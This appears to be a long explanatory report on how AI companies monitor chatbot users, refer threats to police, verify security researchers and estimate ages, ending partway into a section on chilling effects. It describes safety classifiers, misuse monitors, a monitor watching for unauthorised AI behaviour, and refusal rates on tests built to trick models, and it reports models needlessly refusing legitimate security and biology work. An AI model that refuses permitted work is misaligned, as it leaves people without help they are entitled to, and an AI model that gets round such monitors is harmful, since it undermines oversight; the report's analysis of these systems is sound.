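Now suppose, using invented numbers, that 5,000 accounts a year look like Van Rootselaar's and that two of their owners, or 0.04%, will carry out an attack. OpenAI should report all 5,000 if reports always work, and none if reports work one time in ten. Reporting them all would mean about 1,250 referrals a quarter, roughly six times as many as OpenAI made in the third quarter of 2026, and 4,998 of the people reported would never have attacked anyone. The example shows that the right threshold depends heavily on what the police can do with a report, which OpenAI doesn't control.

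A less drastic response than calling the police would lower C and justify acting on weaker evidence. Van Rootselaar was 17 when OpenAI banned her, so OpenAI might have been able to alert a parent if today's system had existed and their accounts had been linked. The parent could then have locked up the guns more securely, but the alert would have been useless if the parent already knew how troubled she was and had no better way to help.

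OpenAI already had a system for spotting banned users who returned, but it found her second account only after the police had named her. Lowering the threshold for police reports would not have fixed this failure of detection. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, says she used "various accounts" after the ban, while OpenAI has confirmed only one.

Detecting a returning user resembles card-fraud detection much more than predicting a shooting does. The company needs to know whether two accounts belong to the same person, and device details, payment data and login patterns can help. A match would have given reviewers a reason to read her newer messages, possibly including some from the months when she was allegedly planning the attack, though the match itself would not have shown what she intended.

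## Chatbot users reported to the police in Florida, San Francisco and Brazil

OpenAI's staff banned Van Rootselaar without telling the police. In three other cases from 2026, staff at Anthropic or OpenAI reported a user to the police. Nobody has shown that any of the three users had hurt anyone. The police received very different evidence in each case, and in one they had only the company's account of what the user had typed.

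### A diary entry in Florida

A 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told Claude at 5:10 a.m. on 26 September that she was going to "shoot up" the sheriff's office immediately. At 1:07 the next morning, she allegedly wrote that this was the "last chance", that she was "done" and that she had got a new gun that day. Both messages come from an arrest report quoted by Dellinger (2026) in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’*.

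Investigators wrote that Anthropic's platform monitors for key phrases and threatening content. According to *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026), the messages were severe enough to go to human reviewers, who reported them to law enforcement. *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (Tech Times UK, 2026) notes that this account comes from the investigators and that Anthropic has not publicly confirmed it.

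Deputies detained the woman at her home without incident. Court records list a felony charge, dated 30 September, of making a written threat. The charge carries up to 15 years in prison. The court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment, where defendants normally enter a plea, for 2 November. Sheriff Carmine Marceno said she told investigators that she uses AI like a "diary".

Almost 20 hours after announcing an immediate attack, she messaged Claude again and had attacked nobody. That is some evidence that she hadn't meant the first message literally. The second message is harder to dismiss, because a new gun would be a real step towards an attack, and deputies could look for one. But a suicidal person might also write "I'm done", and a new gun would be just as alarming in that case.

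### A claimed joke about Anthropic's chief executive

On a Friday afternoon in August, a Claude user claimed to have bought an AR-15 rifle and named Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as his target. Anthropic told the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account. These details come from *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), which summarises reporting by The San Francisco Standard, a local news site. The man told the Standard he had been joking. By 4 September, the police had not arrested or charged him.

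Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* dates the call to the previous year, but Brinsa places it six weeks before the Florida messages, which makes it August 2026.

According to Common Dreams, the man told Claude that he had Amodei "in his sights", while Anthropic told the police that he "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic". The chats may have included a wider threat that the press hasn't quoted. If they didn't, Anthropic described a threat against one man as a plan to kill everyone at the company. The police couldn't check Anthropic's summary against the chats because they received no transcript.

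Anthropic was also judging a threat against its own people, and it had reason to be careful. Days after the messages, according to press reports that Brinsa cites, security guards stopped a man in the company's lobby who said that an executive would be killed. But reviewers are unlikely to be neutral about a threat to their colleagues, so it is more important that the police see the original words. Eric Goldman, a law professor, told the Standard that he had some sympathy for Anthropic, because a company that stays silent could face serious liability if a crime follows. He also warned that as AI companies become "more hated", they will face more pressure to report people who shouldn't be targets.

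The delay is hard to interpret without knowing when a person first read the messages. If staff read them on Friday and waited until Tuesday to report them, they can't have thought an attack was imminent. But if nobody read them until Tuesday, a real attacker would have had more than three days to act.

Common Dreams treats the case as part of a "pre-crime" programme, citing an American Prospect investigation. Its other evidence is a job advertisement for an intelligence specialist and an interview in which a security manager described using an outside service to track a protest. Neither shows that Anthropic searches activists' chats.

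### Two months of messages in Brazil

On 19 June, police in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo arrested a 36-year-old farmer. They say his messages to ChatGPT over about two months pointed to a possible plan to kill his eight-year-old son, carry out attacks and then kill himself (Diniz, *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*, 2026). Investigators say he researched poisons and considered hiring a gunman (Jornal Pequeno, *Conversas com ChatGPT levam à prisão de pai suspeito*, 2026). His alleged motive was to avoid paying child support (Diário do Nordeste, *ChatGPT*, 2026).

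Accounts differ on the other targets. *Como a IA ajudou a prender um pai que planejava a morte* (Coutinho, 2026) mentions schools and churches, while a later report summarised by Rijo mentions police officers. The arrest came one day before the father allegedly intended to kill his son, according to Bahia Notícias' *Pai é preso após usar ChatGPT para planejar assassinato do próprio filho*.

OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that OpenAI gave investigators only his side of the conversations.

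In mid-August, Diniz described the messages as central to a continuing investigation. Brazilian law generally treats a crime as attempted only once someone has begun to carry it out. If the farmer only researched poisons and considered hiring a gunman, prosecutors may struggle to prove attempted murder.

Based on the published allegations, this is the strongest of the three reports, because it includes a victim, possible methods and a date. It also shows how much harm a mistaken report could do. The previous section's comparison of harms used a single figure for reporting an innocent user, but the harm could range from an awkward conversation with an officer to 54 days in custody. If the harm is ten times greater, the threshold of evidence for a report rises almost tenfold, provided it was low to begin with.

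### Threats, plans, fantasies and distress

American courts treat a statement as a threat if the speaker conveys a serious intention to commit violence. A plan is different because it doesn't have to be communicated to anyone, and most people planning a murder want to keep it secret. If the accusation in Brazil is true, the farmer had a plan but hadn't threatened his son. A fantasy can be as detailed as a plan, but the person doesn't mean to act on it. Somebody in distress may write violent things out of rage or despair without knowing whether they mean them.

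The Florida messages may have been a plan, or an outburst by somebody who needed help. Sending armed deputies makes sense for a plan, but it could be dangerous if the writer is suicidal and has a gun.

How to interpret the San Francisco messages depends on whom the man was addressing. A threat against Amodei typed into his own company's product looks more like a message to the company than one written in a diary would. That makes it easier to read as a real threat, but also as a bad joke, since someone planning a shooting has good reason not to warn the target's employer. Attackers do sometimes reveal their plans, though, so Anthropic couldn't safely assume he was joking.

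Detail only partly separates these cases. According to Waldvogel and De Vynck in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, the Palm Beach County man whom OpenAI reported in May had described waiting by his ex-girlfriend's car to shoot her when she came back from volleyball practice. A crime writer might include the same details, but the anonymous messages his ex-girlfriend had kept distinguished his case from fiction. In Florida and Brazil, the equivalent evidence would be a gun, a purchase of poison or contact with a gunman.

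### Reading half a conversation

The problem in the Brazilian lawyer's complaint doesn't seem to be isolated. The logs that a deputy reviewed in Palm Beach County also contained only the user's messages. The same gap occurred in two countries, although two cases don't establish OpenAI's general practice.

A message like "the second one, tomorrow night" is harmless if the chatbot has just offered two endings for a short story, but frightening if it has just compared two poisons. An investigator who sees only the user's messages can't tell which of these happened.

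The chatbot's replies would also show who introduced an idea. A man who asks how to poison a child has revealed more about himself than one who says he can't cope with his son and then answers the chatbot's leading questions. In a role-play, the chatbot may have set the scene and given the user a part. The replies could show that the user got no useful information, or that he calmed down and agreed to call somebody.

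The chatbot's replies won't always help the user. If ChatGPT repeatedly refused and urged the farmer to seek help, and he kept asking about poisons, the full conversation would look worse for him than his questions alone. Either way, police would understand his messages better if they also had the replies.

One side of a conversation may be enough for a first flag, as with Magnet, but jailing somebody on that basis is much harder to justify. AI companies also have an interest in what the chatbot's replies show, because they face lawsuits alleging that their chatbots encouraged or assisted violence. There is no public evidence that OpenAI left the replies out for this reason, but investigators shouldn't have to depend on the company's choice.

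Anyone who obtains the whole conversation can probably use it in court. According to The Next Web's *A US judge ruled that a fraud defendant's AI chats with Claude* (2026), a federal judge ruled in February 2026 that a fraud defendant's chats with Claude about his legal position were not privileged, partly because Claude isn't a lawyer. The ruling was about lawyers' confidentiality, so it doesn't settle when police may search chats.

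### Whether a diary entry is a threat under Florida law

The law in the Florida case, section 836.10, makes it a crime to send, post or transmit a written threat to kill or injure someone or to carry out a mass shooting. TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary, then Anthropic reported an entry* (2026) explains that the writer must do so in a manner in which another person may view the threat. A threat in a private paper diary would not meet this requirement. Claude isn't a person, so the prosecution must show that somebody else could have seen the messages.

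slabb (2026), in *She used Claude as a diary*, a post on a developers' blog, argues that Anthropic's review policy supplied that somebody. Read literally, the statute supports this. She transmitted the messages to Anthropic's servers, where staff could read them, and staff did read them. On that reading, the company's monitoring supplies part of the very crime that it detects.

Read literally, though, the law could make a violent entry in an online notes app a felony, because staff at many companies can open files that customers store online, at least in some circumstances. The same words on paper would be legal, even if the writer thought both were private.

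In *O'Leary v. State* (2013), a Florida appeals court upheld the conviction of a man who had posted threats against a relative on Facebook. The judges reasoned that people post on Facebook to communicate with others, and that he could have used a private journal or diary to keep his thoughts to himself. The woman in Bonita Springs says she thought she was writing in something like a private journal. The legislature has since broadened the statute, so the 2013 reasoning doesn't decide her case, but it gives her lawyer a useful argument about what counts as communicating.

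The First Amendment may help her more. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors in a threats case must prove the speaker was at least reckless, meaning the speaker knew others might well see the words as threatening violence and went ahead anyway. If she believed that only software would process her messages, she may not have considered how another person would take them. Anthropic's privacy policy mentions disclosure to the police, but many people never read such policies. Marceno's warning that users "need to understand" they are never truly anonymous suggests that some users don't understand this.

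Prosecutors can probably show that another person could view the messages. They will probably find it harder to show that she knew this and ignored the risk of being taken seriously. Her remark about a diary could help them prove that she wrote the messages, but it could also support her claim that she meant them for nobody.

The San Francisco user would be even harder to prosecute. California's main law on criminal threats requires that the speaker intend the victim to take the statement as a threat, and that the statement cause the victim sustained fear. The same sentence typed to Claude could therefore lead to a felony charge in Florida but no charge in California.

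### When a company may tell the police

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what companies that carry or store the public's communications may give the government. An exception for emergencies lets a company disclose messages without a warrant or a request if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The exception doesn't require the company to make a report.

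Congress wrote the Act with email and rented computing in mind, so its application to chatbots is uncertain. If chats are like files that a customer stores with a company, the Act may protect them, although that protection can weaken when the customer has let the company use the files for its own purposes. If chats are messages to the company, the Act lets the company, as their recipient, agree to disclosure. Treating the Florida woman's chats as private notes would strengthen her claim that Anthropic needed an emergency to disclose them and her claim that she threatened nobody. Even if Anthropic broke the Act, that alone normally wouldn't keep the messages out of court.

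Anthropic has published two slightly different standards for disclosure. Its privacy policy, in force since 10 September, allows disclosure that Anthropic believes is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property", as Constantin reports. Its policy on government requests, quoted by Dellinger, normally requires valid legal process but makes an exception for an emergency that may cause "imminent physical harm or death". The privacy policy is broader because it includes property and doesn't require the harm to be imminent. It is also broader than the Act's emergency exception, so if the Act applies, Anthropic would need another legal basis to report a threat to burn down an empty building.

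OpenAI's published standard, an imminent and credible risk to others, is closer to Anthropic's second one. Brinsa objects that Anthropic's policies describe what the company may do without explaining who decides, how quickly, or what happens to conversations it doesn't report.

The Act's emergency exception covers disclosure to American federal, state and local authorities, but not to foreign ones. That may be why OpenAI sent its information on the farmer to the FBI instead of the Brazilian police. But the limit didn't stop OpenAI from contacting the Canadian police directly after the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

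The Constitution's Fourth Amendment separately restricts searches by the government, but not by a private company acting for its own reasons. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a delivery company opened a damaged parcel, found white powder and called federal agents. The Supreme Court held that the agents didn't need a warrant to look again at what the employees had already seen. Any further search would need its own justification.

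Human review can affect whether police need a warrant to read what a company reports, as well as the report's accuracy. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched a user's files to known images of child abuse, and Google reported the files without any employee opening them. A federal appeals court held that an officer who then opened them without a warrant had carried out a search. Other appeals courts have disagreed on similar facts. In Florida, according to the arrest report, Anthropic's reviewers read the messages before the police did, so the deputies who read them probably learned nothing that the reviewers hadn't.

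If a company sends police a year of chats but its staff have read only two messages, police may need a warrant to read the rest. This gives the company a reason to send only those two messages, which avoids the problem but leaves out the context. It is better for reviewers to read the surrounding conversation, including the chatbot's replies, and send everything they have read. Police who want more can then ask a judge.

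The Fourth Amendment can apply to a private company's search if the company is acting on the government's behalf. Courts look at how far the government was involved and whether the company was pursuing its own purposes. A company doesn't normally become the government's agent when the government accepts its tip, but it might if the government asks for more. If the sheriff's office had asked Anthropic to keep reading the woman's new messages and pass them on, the Fourth Amendment would probably have applied to that reading.

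The government can also be involved in a search it didn't specifically request. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules allowed railways to test certain workers for drugs but didn't require it. The Supreme Court still treated the tests as government searches, because the government had removed legal barriers to them and made clear that it wanted them and their results. A defendant might compare this with Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in June 2026, which alleges that ChatGPT contributed to harms including a university shooting. The comparison seems weak for Claude, since the suit concerned another company and Anthropic has its own reasons to look for violent users. It would be stronger if a state agreed to drop such a suit in return for more scanning and reporting.

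### Counting referrals and government requests

Press reports give different counts of Anthropic's referrals. Brinsa counts two within six weeks, in San Francisco and Florida. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, calls the Florida chat "at least the third such conversation to reach police since August", which could include chats with other companies' products. On 3 December, Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* described another referral, in which Anthropic gave the FBI the messages and user data of a man in South Korea who had threatened the company's headquarters. Police visited him and found no dangerous materials.

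That makes at least three publicly known cases in which Anthropic reported a threat of violence. The true number may be much higher, because referrals that lead to no further action rarely make the news. Two of the three known threats were against Anthropic itself. The company may apply a lower threshold for reporting threats against its own staff, or journalists may find those cases more interesting. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers other kinds of misuse such as hacking and scams, also mentions sharing intelligence with authorities "where appropriate".

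OpenAI publishes more figures, but most of them cover government data requests, which the authorities initiate. OpenAI divides these requests into three types. Non-content requests, such as subpoenas, are for details like a name, email address or payment record. Content requests, such as search warrants, are for what a user typed or uploaded and the output they received. In emergency requests, police ask for data to prevent death or serious injury. The 2026 figures below come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page.

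| Type of request | Received, July–December 2025 | Led to disclosure | Accounts disclosed | Received, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 224 | 146 | 307 | 620 |
| Content | 75 | 62 | 84 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 1 | 28 |

Total requests rose from 309 to 794 between the two periods. The table leaves out national security requests, which American companies may report only in broad ranges. OpenAI's range for late 2025 was 0 to 249. The table also leaves out the 126,597 reports that OpenAI sent in the first half of 2026 to the national clearing house for child sexual abuse material. Those reports are mandatory, so they are neither government requests nor voluntary referrals.

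Police made 28 emergency requests to OpenAI in six months, while OpenAI made over 200 referrals in the next three months. OpenAI therefore seems to raise most of the known alarms about violence on ChatGPT. A referral can lead to a later warrant, so one user may appear in both sets of figures.

In late 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 83% of content requests but only one of the ten emergency requests. It gives no reasons for the other nine. Some may have concerned people with no account, and others may have failed to show an emergency. OpenAI can question the danger police describe in an emergency request before it discloses anything. If OpenAI reports a user on its own initiative, the police have to check its assessment of the danger, and they need the conversation to do that.

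## Verified access for security researchers and age checks on ChatGPT

Suppose a hospital hires a tester to find out whether outsiders can reach its patient records. She asks an AI model to look for a flaw in the login page and write code that exploits it. An intruder who wants the records would ask for the same code. This kind of security research is what the security company Escape calls "dual-use by nature", because showing that a flaw is exploitable means carrying out the attack.

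Watching the tester for longer wouldn't help much. A click farm looks odd once you see all its clicks together, but a professional tester's history is full of attempted break-ins. The hospital's permission distinguishes her from the intruder. OpenAI forbids dual-use cyber activity that has malicious intent, lacks proper authorisation or exceeds it, but a request for code may contain no evidence of any of these, and the intruder can also claim to have permission.

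AI companies have begun asking security researchers to prove who they are, because identity is easier to check than purpose. Banks do a similar check on card payments to confirm that the payer is the cardholder.

### OpenAI's trusted access programme

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, then added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of security products. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking that a fix works. Daybreak Red covers authorised attacks and advanced research, and gives access to specialised models.

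GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model for approved researchers, completed 95% of a set of advanced security requests, while the standard GPT-5.6 completed 1.5%, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). An honest researcher without approval would therefore get almost no help from the standard model with such requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been complaining of high refusal rates.

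Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan and pass an identity check that includes a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a hardware security key, a small device that proves they are the account holder when they sign in. The key makes a trusted account much harder to steal, but it doesn't show that the account holder has good intentions.

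Organisations describe their security work and the systems they expect to use. Their answers become part of their contract with OpenAI, so a company that lies about its purpose breaks both the contract and the usage policy. Organisations may use Daybreak only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they can't pass the access on to customers.

The checks became more important with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. It was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of its development and release to strengthen the safeguards, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

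GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model announced in November, is more restricted. OpenAI offered it first to a small number of approved customers because of fears that it could greatly strengthen cyberattacks, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026). Customers need Daybreak Red, separate approval for the model, and a list of the internet addresses they will send requests from. OpenAI trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. That should stop a model working on the hospital's systems from attacking a supplier's, but an intruder could also set a scope.

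Independent researchers also have only partial access to the newest general models. GPT-6.2 Astra refuses fewer requests only from users with Daybreak Red, which individuals can't apply for. An independent researcher who passes every check open to her will still get the model's ordinary refusals.

### What OpenAI still monitors

OpenAI continues to monitor users after approving them. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists threats that an identity check alone can't remove: a user may combine harmless-looking steps across sessions and accounts, a thief may take over a trusted account, and an approved user may go beyond the agreed scope. The model may also fail to refuse. On tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would have to catch the remaining 8.5%.

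Those safeguards include software that monitors conversations in real time. For GPT-5.6, a fast classifier scanned every conversation for cyber or biological content, and a second model then checked whether a reply broke the rules, according to a summary by the security vendor NeuralTrust. OpenAI built Astra's safeguards on that system. Although it has added identity checks, OpenAI still rates some accounts as higher risk. For these accounts, Astra can refuse most of the dual-use requests it would normally answer, and the monitors use more context.

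According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI may temporarily cut off a customer who uses the specialised models through the API (the interface that lets other software use them) while it reviews suspicious activity that passes a threshold. If a business gives each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access. Customers can appeal to support instead of waiting for the seven-day restriction to end.

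OpenAI warned before Astra's release that the safeguards might also slow or stop tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, particularly long-running agent tasks. Some of these stops come from a monitor that looks for unauthorised behaviour by the AI itself, so they are not evidence of misuse by the user.

### Anthropic's version

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated in October 2026, has a similar structure. It places approved users in one of three groups: Defense Access for work such as investigating break-ins, Red Team Access for authorised attacks, and Specialized Access for attacks on critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

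| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals can get | Daybreak Blue | Defense Access |
| Only organisations can get | Daybreak Red, and GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval | Red Team Access and Specialized Access |
| Identity check for individuals | Government ID | Government photo ID and possibly a live selfie |
| Extra account security for individuals | Hardware security key | Multi-factor sign-in and short-lived access keys |
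| After an unsuccessful application | Another attempt if the system offers one | A new application after seven days |

Anthropic's lowest tier includes its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models from the 5.1 and 5.5 generations onward, so individuals can use newer models too. The safeguards vary by tier.

For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks for evidence of past work as well as identity. An established testing firm can offer an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, and supply a client reference or redacted documents from the past year. A year-old firm with certified staff is much harder to fake than a job description, but the rule also excludes a skilled tester who started a business last month.

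Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. By default, participants must also accept human review of automated flags. The hospital's tester would therefore give Anthropic her passport, and software, and sometimes staff, would still examine her work. In return, she would meet fewer refusals.

### Published error rates

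These companies publish more about what their models refuse than about how often they wrongly restrict users. Anthropic says it is still reducing false positives for approved work but gives no rate on its programme page. OpenAI expects its API checks to affect "only a small portion of traffic", but that could still include a large share of security researchers' traffic.

According to the Astra system card, Astra needlessly refused about 2.2% of harmless biology prompts, twice the 1.1% rate of the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On the most dangerous prompts, the share of unsafe responses fell from 5.7% to 0.2%. Many people would accept that trade-off, especially since a needless refusal only wastes a biologist's time. But the errors add up. If they were independent, a biologist who sent 50 similar prompts would have about a 67% chance of at least one needless refusal.

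Those figures describe the model's answers to test prompts. They don't measure how often OpenAI's monitors flag innocent accounts or how often the company bans them, and a ban harms the user far more than a refusal does.

### A recruiter's ban and the appeal process

In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a post on OpenAI's forum, the user tanwe reported losing a ChatGPT account for "Cyber Abuse". The user works in cybersecurity recruitment and had been pasting candidates' CVs into ChatGPT to screen them. The CVs contained phrases such as "exploit development", which described the candidates' work. OpenAI rejected the user's appeal and said it would consider no further appeals.

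The explanation is plausible, because Anthropic found using Clio that its own classifiers had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with CVs. But nobody outside OpenAI can see what else was in the account. The recruiter suspects that no person read the appeal, because other users had quoted the same rejection sentence. That is weak evidence, since staff might also send a standard reply after a careful review. A forum moderator moved the complaint to a private support ticket, and its outcome isn't public.

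The recruiter also mentions a wave of similar bans. Like complaints about declined card payments, forum posts can't show how common such errors are.

OpenAI normally emails a banned user a notice with an appeal link. A user who can't open that email can fill in a separate form, and one who never received it can contact support. OpenAI asks for account details and any context that might explain the activity, but an innocent user can supply that context only if she knows what caused the ban. The recruiter knew only the category, "Cyber Abuse", and guessed the cause. In Europe, the provider may owe the user a fuller explanation, depending on how the law classifies the service and the decision.

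Verification itself causes disputes. OpenAI doesn't let support staff overrule a failed identity check or explain why it failed. It has also removed access from some approved individuals after correcting a fault in its verification process. OpenAI apologised and let them reapply, but didn't guarantee they would regain access.

### How ChatGPT estimates age

ChatGPT's software first estimates a user's age, and the user may then correct the estimate with a document or a selfie. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day they are active and patterns of use over time. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics a user discusses.

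When the model is unsure of a person's age or lacks information, OpenAI treats them as a teenager. The account stays open, but ChatGPT for Teens restricts content such as graphic violence and romantic role-play. It also limits answers about firearms even when a question "appears harmless", according to *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* (Chen, 2026). An adult misjudged as a teenager would face the same limits, which would quickly affect someone writing a crime novel.

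An adult whom the software has moved into the teen version receives an email and a prompt to verify her age. She sends a live selfie, a government ID or both to Persona, an outside company. If Persona confirms that she is an adult, OpenAI lifts the restrictions and stops predicting her age. OpenAI promised misjudged adults a "fast, simple way" to confirm their age, but not every account has the verification option.

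Neither OpenAI's announcement nor its help page gives an error rate. A November 2025 test by the Family Online Safety Institute found weaknesses in age assurance, but it used a simulated teenager's account and predates ChatGPT for Teens, as TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) points out. Errors are probably more common for some users than others. For example, the software may estimate a younger age for a teacher who prepares lessons in the afternoon, or an adult still finishing school, than for an accountant.

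Invented numbers show what the cautious default could cost. Suppose that 10 million of a service's 100 million users are under 18.

| Setting | Teenagers placed in the teen version | Adults placed in the teen version | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less cautious: 90% of teenagers, 5% of adults | 9 million | 4.5 million | 67% |
| More cautious: 98% of teenagers, 15% of adults | 9.8 million | 13.5 million | 42% |

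The cautious setting protects 800,000 more teenagers and restricts 9 million more adults. Its precision is still far higher than that of the hypothetical detector for people planning serious harm, because teenagers are much more common than such people. The harm to each wrongly restricted adult is also modest, provided they can correct the error.

Age is also easier to verify than intent because a document can prove it. Each adult who verifies their age gives OpenAI a fairly reliable label for improving the model. But OpenAI will learn more readily about the adults it wrongly restricts than about the teenagers it misses, because a 15-year-old whom the software takes for an adult has little reason to report the mistake. Some wrongly restricted adults won't bother to verify their age either.

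### The privacy cost of each method

Predicting age from behaviour spares most adults from showing identification. At the less cautious setting above, 4.5 million adults would have a reason to verify their age, whereas a universal requirement would apply to all 90 million. But the software analyses the habits of everyone who hasn't verified, including adults it judges correctly. An adult who objects can avoid this by verifying, if her account has the option, but she then has to provide proof of her age.

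OpenAI tries to limit what verification reveals. Persona deletes the ID or selfie within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age, which is much less revealing than a permanent file of chats. The request still isn't trivial, because a selfie check analyses the user's face. Biometric Update criticises OpenAI for calling the check "identity verification" without plainly using words like "biometrics" or "facial recognition".

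To get verified access, security researchers reveal their identity and professional history, and the company still monitors their conversations. Those conversations may describe unpublished flaws in a client's systems, which would be valuable to a thief. Anthropic's retention rule makes misuse easier to investigate, but it also leaves more data for a thief to steal.

### People whom verification excludes

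Some people can't verify their identity. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and both companies require government documents from individuals. When OpenAI introduced identity checks for organisations in 2025, Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* predicted that it would accept IDs only from permitted countries. That would exclude researchers in other countries, some of whom may also be defending hospitals.

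Access also depends on money and age. Neither company offers these programmes on a free plan, and OpenAI's individual applicants need a hardware key. A 17-year-old can't join Daybreak, even with a good record of finding flaws and reporting them responsibly.

Most people outside these programmes lose only certain kinds of help, but age checks can have harsher results. In Italy, users have 60 days to verify their age, after which OpenAI disables their account until they do. Persona may ask Italian users for both an ID and a selfie, so someone without an ID could lose the service altogether.

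### Whether verified users can be trusted

A passport identifies a tester but doesn't rule out misuse. An honest employee may later turn against her employer, and a certified tester may try the same code on a company that never hired her. Soon after OpenAI began its checks in 2025, the analyst Litan argued in IT Brew (2025) that preventing misuse also requires profiling users.

Verification can be useful even if some of the people it approves are dishonest. Suppose that 10,000 people want help with exploit code and 100 of them are intruders. A check that approves 90% of the honest people and 5% of the intruders lets in 8,910 honest people and five intruders. The share of intruders falls from 1% to about 0.06% before anyone has read a message. However, the check also turns away 990 honest people.

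That result also changes how the company should treat later flags. With 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, a monitor watching all 10,000 people would be correct in about 90% of its flags. Among the approved users, it would flag four or five intruders and about nine defenders, so only about a third of its flags would be correct. A flag on a verified user is therefore weaker evidence than the same flag on an unverified user, but an approved intruder can do more damage because the model refuses less. A quick human review is thus a better response than an automatic ban.

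Verification also makes offenders accountable. An approved tester who attacks a company has given her name, and she can't return after a ban as easily as Van Rootselaar did, at least if the AI company compares new applicants with people it has banned. The prospect of being identified may deter her, but it will do less to deter an intruder who uses a stolen identity or goes to another company's model. OpenAI has tried to close one way around its checks by requiring services that pass on direct access to its models to get its approval and examine suspected misuse. The requirement took effect on 20 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026).

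The reply to the privacy objection is that closely monitoring a few thousand approved users could spare hundreds of millions of others the same scrutiny. If ordinary accounts can't obtain working attacks, the company has less reason to build a detailed history of everyone who asks for one. The benefit is only partial so far, because software still has to scan ordinary conversations for requests the model should refuse. But the company can refuse a request without deciding that the person is dangerous. An unapproved tester who asks for exploit code can get a refusal and an invitation to apply, which is far better for her than a suspension based on a guess about her motives.

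Judging by their published requirements, neither company routinely checks whether a system's owner has agreed to a particular test. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, but it relies largely on their word. The company could call the hospital to find out, much as a bank texts a cardholder, but this would delay urgent work, and the company would need to know that the person who answered spoke for the hospital.

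## Whether people hold back when they know they are watched

Monitoring affects people who are wrongly flagged or fail an identity check. It may also affect people who are never flagged, if they stop asking lawful questions because a stranger might read them. This is a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful activity because they fear being watched or punished. For example, a novelist who decides not to ask how her character would get a rifle loses useful help, even though no detector wrongly flagged her.

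American courts have been reluctant to recognise a harm when people hold back for fear of being watched. Penney (2016) recounts in *Chilling Effects* that in 1972 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the army's data-gathering because a "subjective 'chill'" was no substitute for a specific harm. In 2013 it called similar fears about the National Security Agency "too speculative". Such harm is hard to prove because there is no record of the questions people didn't ask.

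The best evidence comes from a case in which the public suddenly learned about surveillance. On 6 June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked about the NSA's internet surveillance, including PRISM, a programme that collected data from large technology companies. According to *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2015), the leaked slides dated Google's involvement to January 2009. Because the surveillance had been running for years, any change in behaviour that June was a reaction to the news of it.

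### Wikipedia articles on terrorism

Penney counted the monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The topics came from a Department of Homeland Security list of terrorism keywords and ranged from "car bomb" to "Pakistan". Together, the articles averaged 2.78 million views a month before the disclosures and 2.25 million afterwards, a fall of 19%.

Views might have been falling anyway, so Penney fitted a model that separates a sudden drop from a gradual trend:

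views = β₀ + β₁ × month + β₂ × after + β₃ × months since June 2013 + error

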